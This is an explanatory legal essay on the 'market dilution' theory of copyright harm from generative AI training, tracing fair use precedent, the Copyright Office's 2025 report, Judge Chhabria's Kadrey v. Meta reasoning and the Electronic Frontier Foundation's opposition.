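# The market dilution theory of copyright harm from generative AI, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's case against it

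## Fair use, market harm and what is in dispute

Market dilution is a theory of harm in United States copyright law that applies when a company copies existing works to build generative AI. Under the theory, the harm includes sales that authors lose when the AI helps fill the market with new works, even if those works copy nothing that copyright protects. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, endorsed the idea in May 2025. Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, took it up a month later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties nonprofit known as EFF, attacked it in an amicus brief, which someone outside a case files to inform or persuade the court.

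Many cases could depend on the answer. The copyright attorney Barbara Bruni wrote in *Training on Trial* that nearly one hundred US copyright suits over generative AI were active as of March 2026. Most allege that developers trained their systems on copyrighted works without permission.

### What copyright covers and what it leaves free

A copyright gives its owner several exclusive rights in a work, including the rights to reproduce it and to distribute copies to the public. These rights cover the author's expression, such as the sentences of a novel or the melody of a song, but not the ideas it conveys. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form an author gives it. Lawyers call this the idea-expression distinction. The section doesn't mention style or genre, but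 courts treat both as unprotected, and one appeals court observed that no poet can own the sonnet or the limerick.

Another writer can use a novel's premise, setting and mood without infringing its copyright. To win an infringement suit, a copyright owner must usually show that the later work is substantially similar to the protected expression in the earlier one. A plot can be detailed enough to count as expression, and courts decide case by case when a plot has reached that point.

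### The four factors

Some copying of protected expression is lawful too. Section 107 of the Act provides that fair use of a work is no infringement, and gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples. It then lists four factors for a court to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
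2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user copied, and how substantial that portion is in relation to the whole;
4. "the effect of the use", which a court must measure "upon the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work".

Courts have no formula for combining the four fair use factors. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on OpenAI's side of a New York lawsuit, describes how the Supreme Court's emphasis has changed. In 1985 the Court called the fourth factor the most important. In 1994 it also stressed the first, and those two factors now decide many cases.

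The first factor depends mostly on whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds a new purpose or character to what the user copied. The usual examples are a parody of a song and a search engine that scans whole books to tell people which ones contain a given phrase. Transformation also affects the fourth factor, because someone who copies a book for a new purpose is less likely to sell a replacement for it. Generative AI weakens that link because, as Bruni argues, transformative uses once served a separate market from the original, but a language model may serve a purpose quite unlike a novel's and still produce something that competes with novels.

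The fourth factor has never covered every loss. A harsh review that quotes from a book can destroy the book's sales, but the reviewer owes nothing because nobody reads the review in place of the book. Lawyers use the term "cognizable harm" for losses that count under copyright law, and the dispute over dilution is mostly about whether it qualifies. Courts also ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so a loss that seems trivial in one case may matter if many others did the same. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that judges may also weigh the public benefits of the copying against the money the copyright owner could lose.

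### Why training involves copying, and why most outputs do not

A language model learns from existing text to predict which words are likely to follow the words it has received. The developer collects and stores the text, then feeds it through the model, which involves making copies and converting them into numbers that represent words and the relations between them. Image models learn from pictures paired with descriptions and music models from existing music, so their developers also have to copy the works first. One dataset that Bruni cites, LAION-5B, contains more than five billion pairs of images and text, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation puts the size of Common Crawl, a web archive used to train many language models, at more than 9.5 petabytes. A developer that copies a whole novel has reproduced it in the ordinary legal sense, even if no one ever reads the copy. AI companies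 need the fair use defence because of these training copies.

The finished model, unlike an archive, composes new text from patterns drawn from a vast number of works, so a request for a sea story seldom returns an existing one. The best-known test of this comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which a group of authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models before Judge Chhabria. *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open*, a critical commentary by Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that speaks for authors, quotes the judge's account. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract training text and could get no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 in 60 per cent of tests with the Llama model most prone to repetition, and testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

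Those results concern one family of models, which Meta had trained further to keep it from reproducing its training data. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models can generate portions of its articles, and Disney is suing the image company Midjourney over pictures of Disney characters. The Department of Justice, arguing for OpenAI's position, maintains that at most a very small fraction of outputs would expose protected parts of the works in the training data, but it gives no figure. Most outputs probably infringe nothing. The parties to suits like these still dispute whether some do, but the dilution theory does not depend on the answer.

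### Three harms that rightsholders allege

Judge Chhabria listed three ways authors might try to show that AI training damages their market. Suppose a company has copied a novelist's six mysteries about a harbour pilot in a Maine fishing town to train a language model.

Direct substitution happens if a reader asks the model for the third mystery, receives the text or something very close to it, and never buys the book. Both camps accept that this loss counts, because the reader has obtained the novelist's own expression without paying her. Authors have lacked proof that it happens, at least in *Kadrey*. Judge Chhabria rejected the claim there at summary judgment, based on the tests on Llama. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial that a judge gives when the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to decide.

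A claim for lost licensing fees does not depend on what the model produces or whether anyone reads it. The novelist argues that the company should have paid for permission to train on her books, and that the unpaid fee is itself a harm to her market. Judge Chhabria refused to count this loss, as did William Alsup, the judge in a parallel case against the AI company Anthropic. In *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use*, Wakefield, Hayes and colleagues explain the objection that the argument is circular. Because fair use is unpaid, every copyright owner could claim a lost fee, and the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

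Rightsholders still make this argument. In an amicus brief in the New York litigation, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, contends that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist and that harm to them counts. Evidence of actual deals makes the loss less hypothetical, but it does not by itself answer the charge of circularity, which is about whether the novelist had a right to the fee in the first place. Bruni warns against inventing a market in order to find harm to it, and also against dismissing a real one too quickly because the use is transformative.

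In market dilution, the harm comes from competing books that other people make with the model. Suppose thousands of users ask it for mysteries set in cold little ports and sell the results for a dollar or two. None of these books copies a sentence, a character or a scene from the novelist. Some of her readers buy them and skip her seventh mystery. Others would have bought hers but never see it, because the online shop now lists several hundred similar titles first. Judge Chhabria described both kinds of harm and reasoned that either would reduce an author's incentive to write.

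The novelist in this example could not successfully sue over any of the new books, and she would have no complaint if a human rival had written them unaided. Market dilution is the only one of the three harms that counts competition from works that copy nothing protected. Direct substitution requires an output that reproduces her expression or comes close to it, while the claim for licensing fees involves no competing work. The dilution theory links the copying of her entire books for training to outputs that copy nothing protected from them, although copyright law ordinarily judges the two separately.

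### The two positions

Supporters of the theory hold that copyright exists to give people an incentive to create. They conclude that courts should count the income authors lose when copying their work leads to large numbers of competing works, whether or not those works infringe. EFF and its allies hold that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition by works that take none of their expression, and that losses from such competition don't count under the fourth fair use factor, however large they are.

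Both sides cite Supreme Court decisions on fair use, which bind every lower court, but none of those decisions concerned generative AI. The two rulings that address dilution directly carry much less authority, because Judges Chhabria and Alsup sit on a federal trial court, whose rulings other judges are free to reject. Critics also dismiss the dilution passage in *Kadrey* as dicta, or remarks in an opinion that the result did not require. The Department of Justice uses the word, as did the law professor Edward Lee (2025) in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The label looks right, because Judge Chhabria found that the authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution, so Meta would have won whether or not the theory was sound. But the Justice Department's filing has no greater force. As Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* points out, a statement of interest records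 the executive branch's position and is not a source of law.

The argument is now running in New York, where news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, wrote in November that 55 outside parties had joined the case as amici, besides her own organisation, Authors Alliance. The main events up to that point were these:

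- May 2025: The Copyright Office releases a pre-publication report on AI training. It endorses market dilution while conceding, as Lee notes in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025), that this is "uncharted territory".
- 23 June 2025: In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup rules that training on books was fair use and rejects the dilution argument. He sends claims over Anthropic's library of pirated books to trial.
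- 25 June 2025: In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria also finds fair use, but writes that dilution could defeat the defence in a case with better evidence.
- 27 April 2026: EFF files its brief in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics.
- 1 September 2026: The Department of Justice files its statement in the OpenAI litigation and rejects the theory.
- 29 September 2026: The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rules against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that trained a legal search engine on a competitor's case summaries. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports it as the first appeals ruling on fair use in AI training. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, notes that the search engine was not generative: it returned passages from existing judicial opinions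 and wrote nothing new.

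## How courts judged market harm before generative AI

No court ruled on whether training a generative model is fair use until June 2025, so both sides argue from older disputes about videotape recorders, presidential memoirs, rap songs and game consoles. In each, someone copied protected expression without permission, and a court had to decide which of the owner's losses to count. Supreme Court rulings bind every judge hearing the AI suits. Ninth Circuit rulings also bind the trial judges in California who hear the suits against Meta and Anthropic, and Second Circuit rulings bind those in New York, where OpenAI is defending itself.

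### Sales lost to the copy itself

In 1979 *The Nation*, a political magazine, obtained the unpublished memoirs of former President Gerald Ford and ran an article that quoted some 300 words of them. *Time*, which had bought the right to print excerpts first, cancelled its plans and refused to pay the $12,500 it still owed. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court counted the loss of that payment as market harm and rejected the fair use defence. Three hundred words from a 655-page typescript were enough because they competed directly with what *Time* had paid to print first, Ford's own account of why he pardoned Richard Nixon.

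The appeals court had seen no proof that *Time* withdrew because of Ford's wording rather than the news in it, which anyone may report. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that once a copyright owner shows a reasonable probability that the infringement caused a loss, the infringer must show that the loss would have happened without any copying of protected expression. Either side of the AI dispute could use that rule. A developer could argue that a model's ability to produce large numbers of mysteries does not depend on any one novelist's sentences, and the novelist could reply that the model could not write mysteries at all if it had copied no novels.

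The Court also said that an owner need only show that the use would harm the potential market for the work if it "should become widespread". One article cost Ford's publishers $12,500, but a rule allowing every magazine to do the same would have damaged the whole trade in advance excerpts. Quoting a Senate report, the justices noted that small infringements, multiplied many times, add up to a major inroad on copyright.

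The dilution theory requires the same kind of addition. The Senate committee was adding up infringements, but the cheap port-town mysteries in the earlier example don't infringe, so a court has to multiply the defendant's conduct instead. For an AI company, that conduct is copying books to train a model. The court has to imagine every developer doing the same, and then decide which of the resulting losses count.

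A year before the Ford case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim that depended on forecasts of harm. Universal and Disney sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax videotape recorder, because viewers were recording whole programmes at home, mostly to watch them once at a more convenient time. The studios predicted lower ratings and smaller audiences for repeats and in cinemas, and they feared that viewers would skip the advertisements. They admitted that no such harm had occurred yet. The Court held that they could win without proof of actual harm, but only if they showed by a preponderance of the evidence "some meaningful likelihood of future harm". The studios did not meet that standard. The trial judge had found their predictions speculative, a survey had shown that only a quarter of owners fast-forwarded through the advertisements, and television production was more profitable than ever.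 Four of the nine justices dissented.

A novelist who alleges dilution can cite the Betamax ruling to argue that she may sue before her sales fall, and the developer can cite what became of the studios' forecasts of harm. The ruling doesn't help either side much on whether dilution is the right kind of harm, because the studios feared that people would watch the studios' own programmes on tape.

### Losses that courts refuse to count

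The Supreme Court dealt with kinds of harm more directly in 1994, in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*. The rap group 2 Live Crew had used the opening bass riff and first line of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" in a parody, and Orbison's publisher sued. The Court held that a parody that kills demand for the original song causes no harm under copyright law, just as a scathing theatre review causes none. Courts must distinguish criticism that suppresses demand from infringement that captures it by substituting for the original. This distinction doesn't depend on the size of the loss, and the justices accepted that a parody may destroy the original commercially.

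That helps the critics of dilution, who need a precedent for ignoring large losses, but it helps them less than it seems to. A parody suppresses demand in the Court's sense when it persuades people that the original song is ridiculous. A machine-written mystery doesn't do this to a novelist's books, because it meets the same demand at a lower price without persuading anyone that her books are bad. It isn't obviously usurpation either, since it takes none of her expression.

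A less often quoted part of the 1994 ruling concerned the market for non-parody rap versions of "Oh, Pretty Woman", which the publisher had the right to license. 2 Live Crew's song was rap as well as parody, so evidence that it substantially harmed that market would weigh against fair use. Neither side had offered any, which hurt 2 Live Crew because a defendant who relies on fair use has to prove it. The Court sent the case back. It also said that the only harm to such licensed versions that matters is "the harm of market substitution". Those versions would still contain Orbison's song, and nothing in the opinion gives the publisher a claim on the market for new songs that only share its subject, a man admiring a woman in the street.

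Justice Anthony Kennedy came closer to the critics' position in a separate opinion. "Creative works can compete with other creative works for the same market", he wrote, even where their appeal overlaps. But he spoke only for himself, and he was explaining why a true parody deserves protection. Supporters of dilution can build on a footnote in the majority opinion, where the Court described market harm as "a matter of degree" and said its importance varies with the amount of harm and the strength of the other factors.

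Copyright also doesn't protect authors against sales lost because readers got a fact from a copy. Google scanned millions of books without permission for its search engine, which showed users short snippets of the text. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), authors argued that some people would find what they needed in a snippet and never buy the book. Judge Pierre Leval, writing for the Second Circuit, agreed that this would sometimes happen. His example was a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and reads the year in a snippet from a history book. The historian would lose a sale, but copyright wouldn't cover the loss because it doesn't protect historical facts.

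The Electronic Frontier Foundation relies heavily on this passage. Judge Leval had observed that such losses concern interests copyright does not protect, and EFF's lawyers argue that the same is true of the loss when a listener who wanted a certain style of song gets it from an AI tool. Extending the reasoning from facts to styles is a small logical step, since section 102(b) and the case law leave both unprotected.

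Kevin Madigan argues the rightsholders' side in *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement*, a policy memo for the Hudson Institute think tank. He points out that Google's users got information about books, whereas users of a generative model get more works of the same type. He also notes that the Second Circuit thought Google's project "tests the boundaries of fair use" and would probably have ruled the other way if the snippets had been a significant substitute for the books. Judge Leval expected few lost sales and wrote that even a certainty of some loss would not be enough without a meaningful or significant effect. He therefore had no reason to consider what would follow if such losses were enormous.

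### Fees the copier never paid

Copyright owners have had more mixed results when the loss was a licensing fee. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), research scientists at the oil company had photocopied articles from scientific journals for their own files. The Second Circuit focused on eight articles that one scientist had copied from the *Journal of Catalysis*. Evidence of lost subscriptions was thin, but publishers had by then set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy, and the court counted Texaco's unpaid fees as market harm. To avoid circular reasoning, the court considered only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". One judge dissented, arguing that the reasoning was still circular.

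The Supreme Court took up the circularity problem in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from Java, a programming platform Oracle acquired when it bought Sun, to make its Android phone system familiar to programmers. Declaring code consists of the labels programmers use to call ready-made functions. Google wrote its own code to perform those functions, and the copied lines made up about 0.4 per cent of the program, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* Oracle claimed the revenue it might have earned from phones and licensing.

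The U.S. Supreme Court decided the fourth factor for Google on several grounds. Sun had tried and failed to enter the phone market, and its former chief executive testified that Android was not the reason. Android and the desktop version of Java were different products for different devices. The Court also warned of the "danger of circularity" in counting the licence fee Google never paid as market harm.

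The justices also considered the source of Android's profits, and this part of the ruling may matter more to dilution. Enforcing the copyright could have brought Oracle a large share of that money. The majority declined to treat it as owed to Oracle, because much of it reflected the time programmers had spent learning Java, and correspondingly less reflected Sun's investment in creating the code. The majority also weighed the harm to the public if Oracle could enforce its copyright. The labels would become a lock on future programs, and "Oracle alone would hold the key". *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a commentary by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, describes the majority as declining to measure market effects by Oracle's lost revenue.

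A critic of the dilution theory can use both steps of the Supreme Court's reasoning in Google v. Oracle, asking first what the lost money was for and then what the public gains from the new works. But the majority stressed that computer programs are mainly functional and that it was not changing its earlier fair use decisions. It also found that Android and Java did not compete, whereas a machine-written mystery plainly competes with a novelist's.

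Two years later the Court ruled for a copyright owner in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), and rightsholders have relied on the decision ever since. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince in 1981, and *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist work from it once. The artist, Andy Warhol, made sixteen pictures from the photograph. In 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to the magazine's parent company for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. Seven justices held that the first factor favoured her, because her photograph and Warhol's picture served essentially the same purpose in that setting, which was to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. They ruled only on that licence, and both sides now apply the same use-by-use method to AI training.

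The fourth factor was not before the Court in *Warhol*, but the majority linked the first factor to it, because a use that shares the original's purpose is more likely to replace it in the market. According to a study by the law professor Jiarui Liu, which Madigan cites, courts that found a use transformative before *Warhol* also found fair use 94 per cent of the time. After *Warhol*, a finding of transformative use should carry less weight, and market harm more. The decision can't fully support rightsholders' dilution theory, though, because Warhol's picture visibly contained Goldsmith's photograph.

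### Sega and Connectix: whole programs copied to build a rival

Two Ninth Circuit cases about video games are much closer to AI training. Unlike in the disputes above, the copier in each case used the copy to make a competing product that contained almost nothing of the original.

Accolade, an independent games company, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It had considered taking a licence, but Sega insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of every game Accolade produced. So Accolade bought a console and three Sega game cartridges to work out how they communicated. The cartridges held only object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs and people can't read. Accolade's engineers used a program to turn the code of all three games back into readable instructions, printed the results and looked for what the games had in common. Then they loaded the code onto a computer,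 altered it and watched what happened. They wrote a manual describing what the console required, which by their account contained none of Sega's code.

Accolade then produced its own games, most of which it had already developed for other machines. A later version of the console would run a cartridge only if it found the letters S-E-G-A at a certain point, so Accolade added a file of 20 to 25 bytes to supply them. Accolade's employees said that file was the only Sega code in the games, which were between 500,000 and 1.5 million bytes long.

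Sega sued. The trial judge found that Sega had probably lost sales, banned Accolade's games and ordered a recall. The Ninth Circuit reversed. The Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Lets Sega Rival Copy Codes* reported that this was the first binding appellate decision on how copyright applies to reverse engineering. In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.*, Judge Stephen Reinhardt (1992) first rejected Accolade's argument that copies made during development are lawful if the final product is not similar to the original. The Copyright Act makes no exception for copies that nobody outside the company sees, so Accolade needed a defence.

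In *Sega v. Accolade*, Judge Reinhardt accepted Accolade's fair use defense. On the fourth factor, market harm, he wrote that a use can injure a market by diminishing potential sales, interfering with marketability or usurping the market altogether. *The Nation* had usurped the market for the work it copied, but he wrote that the same consequences could not follow from a use like Accolade's, which merely "enables the copier to enter the market for works of the same type". Accolade had become a "legitimate competitor". Players choose a game for what they see and do on the screen, and nothing suggested that Accolade had copied any of that from Sega.

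Judge Reinhardt also observed that hardly anyone would buy two versions of President Ford's memoirs, but people who play video games usually buy several. A football fan might own both Sega's "Joe Montana Football" and Accolade's "Mike Ditka Power Football", so any loss to Sega would be minor. He added that a company that tries to monopolise a market by making competition impossible works against copyright's purpose of encouraging creative work. Accolade's copying had led to more independently designed games for the Genesis, and he called this growth in expression precisely what the Copyright Act was meant to promote.

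Sega also complained that Accolade was free-riding on years of expensive development. In response, the judge cited a 1991 Supreme Court ruling about telephone directories, which held that copyright rewards originality, not effort. Authors and publishers now make much the same complaint about AI companies.

Sony had a stronger claim to real losses eight years later. Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, software that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. To write it, Connectix's engineers copied all of the PlayStation's built-in operating software, known as the BIOS, and copied it again every time they started their computers. The finished product contained none of Sony's code. The trial judge found that Sony would lose console sales to the extent that people bought the program instead.

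In *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation*, Judge William Canby (2000) acknowledged that this might be so but still decided the fourth factor for Connectix. He reasoned that the Virtual Game Station was "modestly transformative" because it let people play in new places and its code was entirely new. It was therefore a legitimate competitor, and "some economic loss" from such competition did not rule out fair use. Sony understandably wanted to control the market for devices that play its games, but copyright did not give it that monopoly.

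Connectix goes further than Accolade's case because the products were closer substitutes. A player might buy two football games, but someone who could play PlayStation games on a Mac had much less reason to buy the console. The court accepted that one product would substitute for the other and allowed it because Sony's copyright did not cover what the two had in common. In 2021 the Supreme Court cited both rulings with approval when it explained why Oracle should not control Android.

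### How far the analogy reaches

AI training plainly resembles the copying in these cases. A developer copies entire works, never shows the public those copies, and learns from them things that no author owns. The model's output mostly contains none of the protected text. If a company may copy three games to learn how to enter the market for games, it is hard to see at first why it may not copy novels to learn how to enter the market for novels. EFF's brief cites neither Sega nor Connectix, which is surprising because it was filed in California, where both are binding.

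Madigan's answer comes largely from Judge Reinhardt's own opinion. The judge allowed the copying because there was no other way to reach the unprotected parts of the program, and he gave Sega's code less protection than "more traditional literary works". Anyone can learn how a mystery works by reading one. The trial judge in the ROSS case distinguished the software rulings because the case involved no computer code whose ideas ROSS could reach only by copying. A developer might correctly reply that a model, unlike a person, can't learn from a book without copying it. But Judge Reinhardt was worried about ideas that nobody could reach without copying, and the conventions of the mystery novel are open to any reader.

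This objection is good against any developer who says that the two cases settle fair use as a whole, but it has less force on market harm alone. Judge Reinhardt discussed the locked-up ideas mainly under the second factor. Under the fourth, he relied on the broader difference between taking over the market for a work and entering the market for works like it.

A less familiar difference is what the copier carried over. Accolade took from Sega's games only the knowledge of how to make its own run on a Genesis, and no player buys a game for that. A language model carries over from novels how dialogue sounds, how suspense builds and when a detective should notice a clue. No author owns those things either, but they are a good part of what readers pay for. So the judge's remark that Accolade had copied nothing that players choose a game for does not readily apply to novels.

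These cases also involved few competing products, as Accolade released six games for the Genesis and Connectix sold one program. Each took skilled people a long time to make, which limited how much competition reverse engineering could produce. Someone who buys six mysteries a year may try a seventh, but not seven hundred. Judge Reinhardt's reassurance about players who buy several games therefore depends on there being few enough games to choose from.

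Still, both judges quoted the rule that a court must imagine the conduct becoming widespread, so they did not overlook scale. If every games company had done what Accolade did, Sega would have faced widespread unlicensed competition, and Judge Reinhardt seems to have thought that would be healthy. But both judges also qualified what they said about loss. Judge Reinhardt described it as "minor", and Judge Canby referred to "some" loss. Neither word was needed if lawful competition never counts, but if it counts when it is large enough, Judge Reinhardt should not have written that the consequences of usurping a market "could not" attach to entering one. The principle in these opinions favors the critics of dilution, though supporters of the theory can fairly say that neither judge was considering a loss that threatened to empty the market.

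### What the precedents leave open

Some of this law is settled. In the Ninth Circuit, a developer must justify the copies it made during development even if its outputs don't infringe. In every circuit, copyright owners must offer more than speculation about future harm. They cannot count demand lost because of criticism, or a licensing fee merely because the defendant didn't pay it. In the Second Circuit, they also cannot count sales lost because the defendant's use supplied unprotected facts. In the Ninth Circuit, creating a competing product does not by itself defeat fair use, at least where the defendant copied functional code to study it.

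But no court in these cases had to decide whether a copyright owner can count as market harm the effect of many new, non-infringing works that other people make with a tool built from copies. Either the copied expression itself reached the public, as with Ford's memoirs and Warhol's portrait of Prince, or the copier released a few lawful products of its own. Judge Chhabria responds to the lack of precedent by saying that no earlier use of copyrighted works had anything like the same capacity to flood a market.

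## The case for counting dilution: the Copyright Office and Judge Chhabria

Judge Chhabria was the first judge to adopt the dilution theory, as Kang notes, but the U.S. Copyright Office had reached much the same view a few weeks earlier in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The Office relied mainly on the wording of the fair use statute, while the judge began with the purpose of copyright.

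### The Copyright Office's reading of the fourth factor

In August 2023 the Copyright Office asked the public how copyright law should treat AI, and it received more than 10,000 comments. It released its conclusions on training on 9 May 2025, in a "pre-publication version" of more than a hundred pages, about two of which deal with dilution.

The comments on market harm split much as the parties do now. The Association of American Publishers wrote that a work clearly loses value when a company copies it to train a model whose output then competes with it. The Copyright Alliance added that AI often harms a creator's whole body of work, or the market more broadly, weakening the incentive to create. Meta responded by quoting Judge Reinhardt's line from the Sega case about entering "the market for works of the same type". Scenario, an AI company, warned that a test based on competition with a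 whole class of works could effectively ban the technology.

The Copyright Office sided with the rightsholders. It wrote, "The statute on its face encompasses any 'effect' upon the potential market." Section 107 doesn't limit the fourth factor to the effects of infringing copies. If "the use" is the copying of a novelist's books for training, and that copying helps a model write mysteries that draw away her readers, her lost sales are an effect of the use.

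The word "effect" can't settle the matter alone, though. A parody that ruins a song also has an effect on the song's market, and the Supreme Court refused to count it in 1994. The Office acknowledged such limits in a footnote, where it wrote that the harm must "arise from an interest protected by copyright" and cited Judge Leval's passage about readers who find a fact in a snippet and don't buy the book. But it never identified which of a novelist's protected interests is harmed when a reader chooses a book containing none of her expression. A supporter could reply that the developer already invaded a protected interest by copying her novels whole, and that the lost sales follow from that copying. The Office's argument needs this step, but the Office didn't spell it out.

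The Copyright Office wrote that AI systems generate content so quickly and at such scale that they "pose a serious risk of diluting markets" for the kinds of work they were trained on. Authors would face more competition for each sale, and readers would have more trouble finding any particular book. The Office gave the example that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the AI was trained on.

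AI-generated tracks can also reduce a songwriter's streaming royalties even if her own audience stays the same, because streaming services generally pay rightsholders from a shared pool according to their share of plays. Universal Music Group complained to the Office about "cheap content oversupply". As an example, the Office cited the case of a man whom prosecutors had charged with collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The case is poor evidence of dilution because the royalties allegedly came from fraud rather than from real listeners choosing AI songs.

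The Office extended the argument to style. It accepted that copyright doesn't protect style as a separate element, but wrote that if training lets a model imitate an artist, the imitations may still hurt her market. It quoted the Writers Guild of America's complaint that screenwriters would have to compete with scripts from systems trained on their own work. It also thought the wave of AI images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, could undermine the studio's licensing. An artist still couldn't sue someone for borrowing her style, and the imitations would count only as evidence against the company that had copied her work to train its model.

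Human writers have always imitated one another, so the Office needed a reason to treat a model differently. Its best reason comes from the law professor Robert Brauneis, whom it quotes in rejecting the argument that training is transformative because it resembles human learning. Training, he writes, "transcends the human limitations that underlie the structure of the exclusive rights". A person who reads a novel remembers it imperfectly and may need a year to write another, while a model analyses perfect copies almost instantly and then writes faster than any person. On this view, the law could safely leave style unprotected because no imitators were fast enough to ruin the authors they imitated.

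Still, the Office expected some AI training to be fair use and some not. It thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, and that noncommercial research that reproduces none of the works would probably be fair use. It thought a developer's fair use defence would probably fail if the developer took expressive works from pirate sites to generate unrestricted competing content when it could reasonably have bought licences.

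The Copyright Office also weighed the benefits to the public and found strong claims on both sides. It observed that producing more works doesn't necessarily serve copyright's goals, which partly answers the argument that more books must be good for readers.

The Office acknowledged that it was in "uncharted territory", and IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) noted that no federal court had tested the theory. The report's standing has since weakened. Within days of its release, the Trump administration dismissed Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden and Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter. The Office had promised a final version "in the near future", but none had appeared by July, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025). The Justice Department then took a conflicting position on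 dilution in a 2026 filing, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's note *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes as a sharp departure from the report on market harm.

### Judge Chhabria's argument

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) suggests that the Office's report guided Judge Chhabria, although he never cited it. He seems to have been considering market dilution already. Authors Alliance reports that he repeatedly brought up the flooding of markets at the *Kadrey* hearing on 1 May 2025, eight days before the Office released its report.

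Judge Chhabria's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), starts from the idea that copyright law is meant "above all else" to preserve people's incentive to create. Authors write partly to earn money, and they would expect to earn less if anyone could copy their books in ways that shrink the market for those books. He therefore thought that almost every fair use case depends on whether allowing the kind of copying at issue would substantially diminish the market for the original.

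On this view, the size of the loss matters more than its cause. A novelist who loses half her income to cheap machine-written mysteries has as much reason to stop writing as one who loses half to piracy. Critics reply that copyright provides its incentive through specific rights and doesn't promise authors any particular income. Judge Chhabria answers that the developer has copied the author's book, which those rights forbid, and is asking to be excused, so a court deciding whether to excuse the copying may consider all its effects on the author's market.

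Judge Chhabria found support for counting dilution in the Supreme Court's statement that market substitution is the "only harm" under the fourth factor, although that statement might seem to rule dilution out. He reasoned that if someone buys a romance novel written by a language model instead of one written by a person, the model's book has substituted for the person's. He called this "indirect" substitution and said that it "is still substitution". A parody is different because it puts people off the original without giving them a replacement.

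Judge Chhabria rejected the argument, made by Meta and the law professors who backed it, that a model's outputs matter only if they infringe, writing that this "can't be right". Lost sales and visibility weaken the incentive to write whether or not the competing books infringe, and he regarded that weakened incentive as the harm copyright aims to prevent. His reading fits the Supreme Court's contrast between suppressing demand and capturing it, but it is harder to reconcile with the facts of the 1994 case, where the only substitutes the Court considered were other versions of the same song.

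Chhabria also explained why no court had relied on dilution before. In an ordinary case, he wrote, a judge compares one original with one later work. A later work that is similar but doesn't infringe may take a few sales from the original, but the fourth factor concerns a "substantially adverse impact", and the law can tolerate "a little bit of competition". Even if many people wrote such works, each would add only one at a time. Earlier digital tools such as Google's book search could at most show people all or part of existing works. A language model can generate "literally millions of secondary works" with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that went into the originals.

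On this account, dilution has always counted but was always too small to change a result. That would explain the lack of precedent without making the theory new law. The Supreme Court has said that fair use must take account of "significant changes in technology", and Judge Chhabria wrote that courts can't "stick their heads in the sand" because a problem hasn't come up before. Troutman Pepper Locke objects that he answered Meta with policy instead of precedent. That is accurate, though he could hardly have cited a precedent if dilution on this scale had never happened before. But the older cases don't clearly support his view that dilution has always counted. If copyright has never recognised losses from lawful competition, a new technology that makes those losses larger doesn't change that.

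Meta also relied on *Sega* and *Connectix*, where the Ninth Circuit protected rivals who had copied whole programs to build new products. Judge Chhabria distinguished those cases. He wrote that Accolade's games and Connectix's software did not benefit from the creative expression in the code the companies had copied, but language models write better because they have trained on expressive books. A model learns from word order, word choice, grammar and syntax, which are how authors express their ideas, whereas Google's book search would work just as well on books full of gibberish.

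That distinction is valid but limited. Meta's own employees had called books the "best resources we can think of" for training, and one of its experts said they are useful because they are "long but consistent". It is less clear that this benefit makes the resulting competition illegitimate, because much of what models gain from books is craft that no author owns. Judge Chhabria agreed elsewhere in the opinion that style isn't copyrightable.

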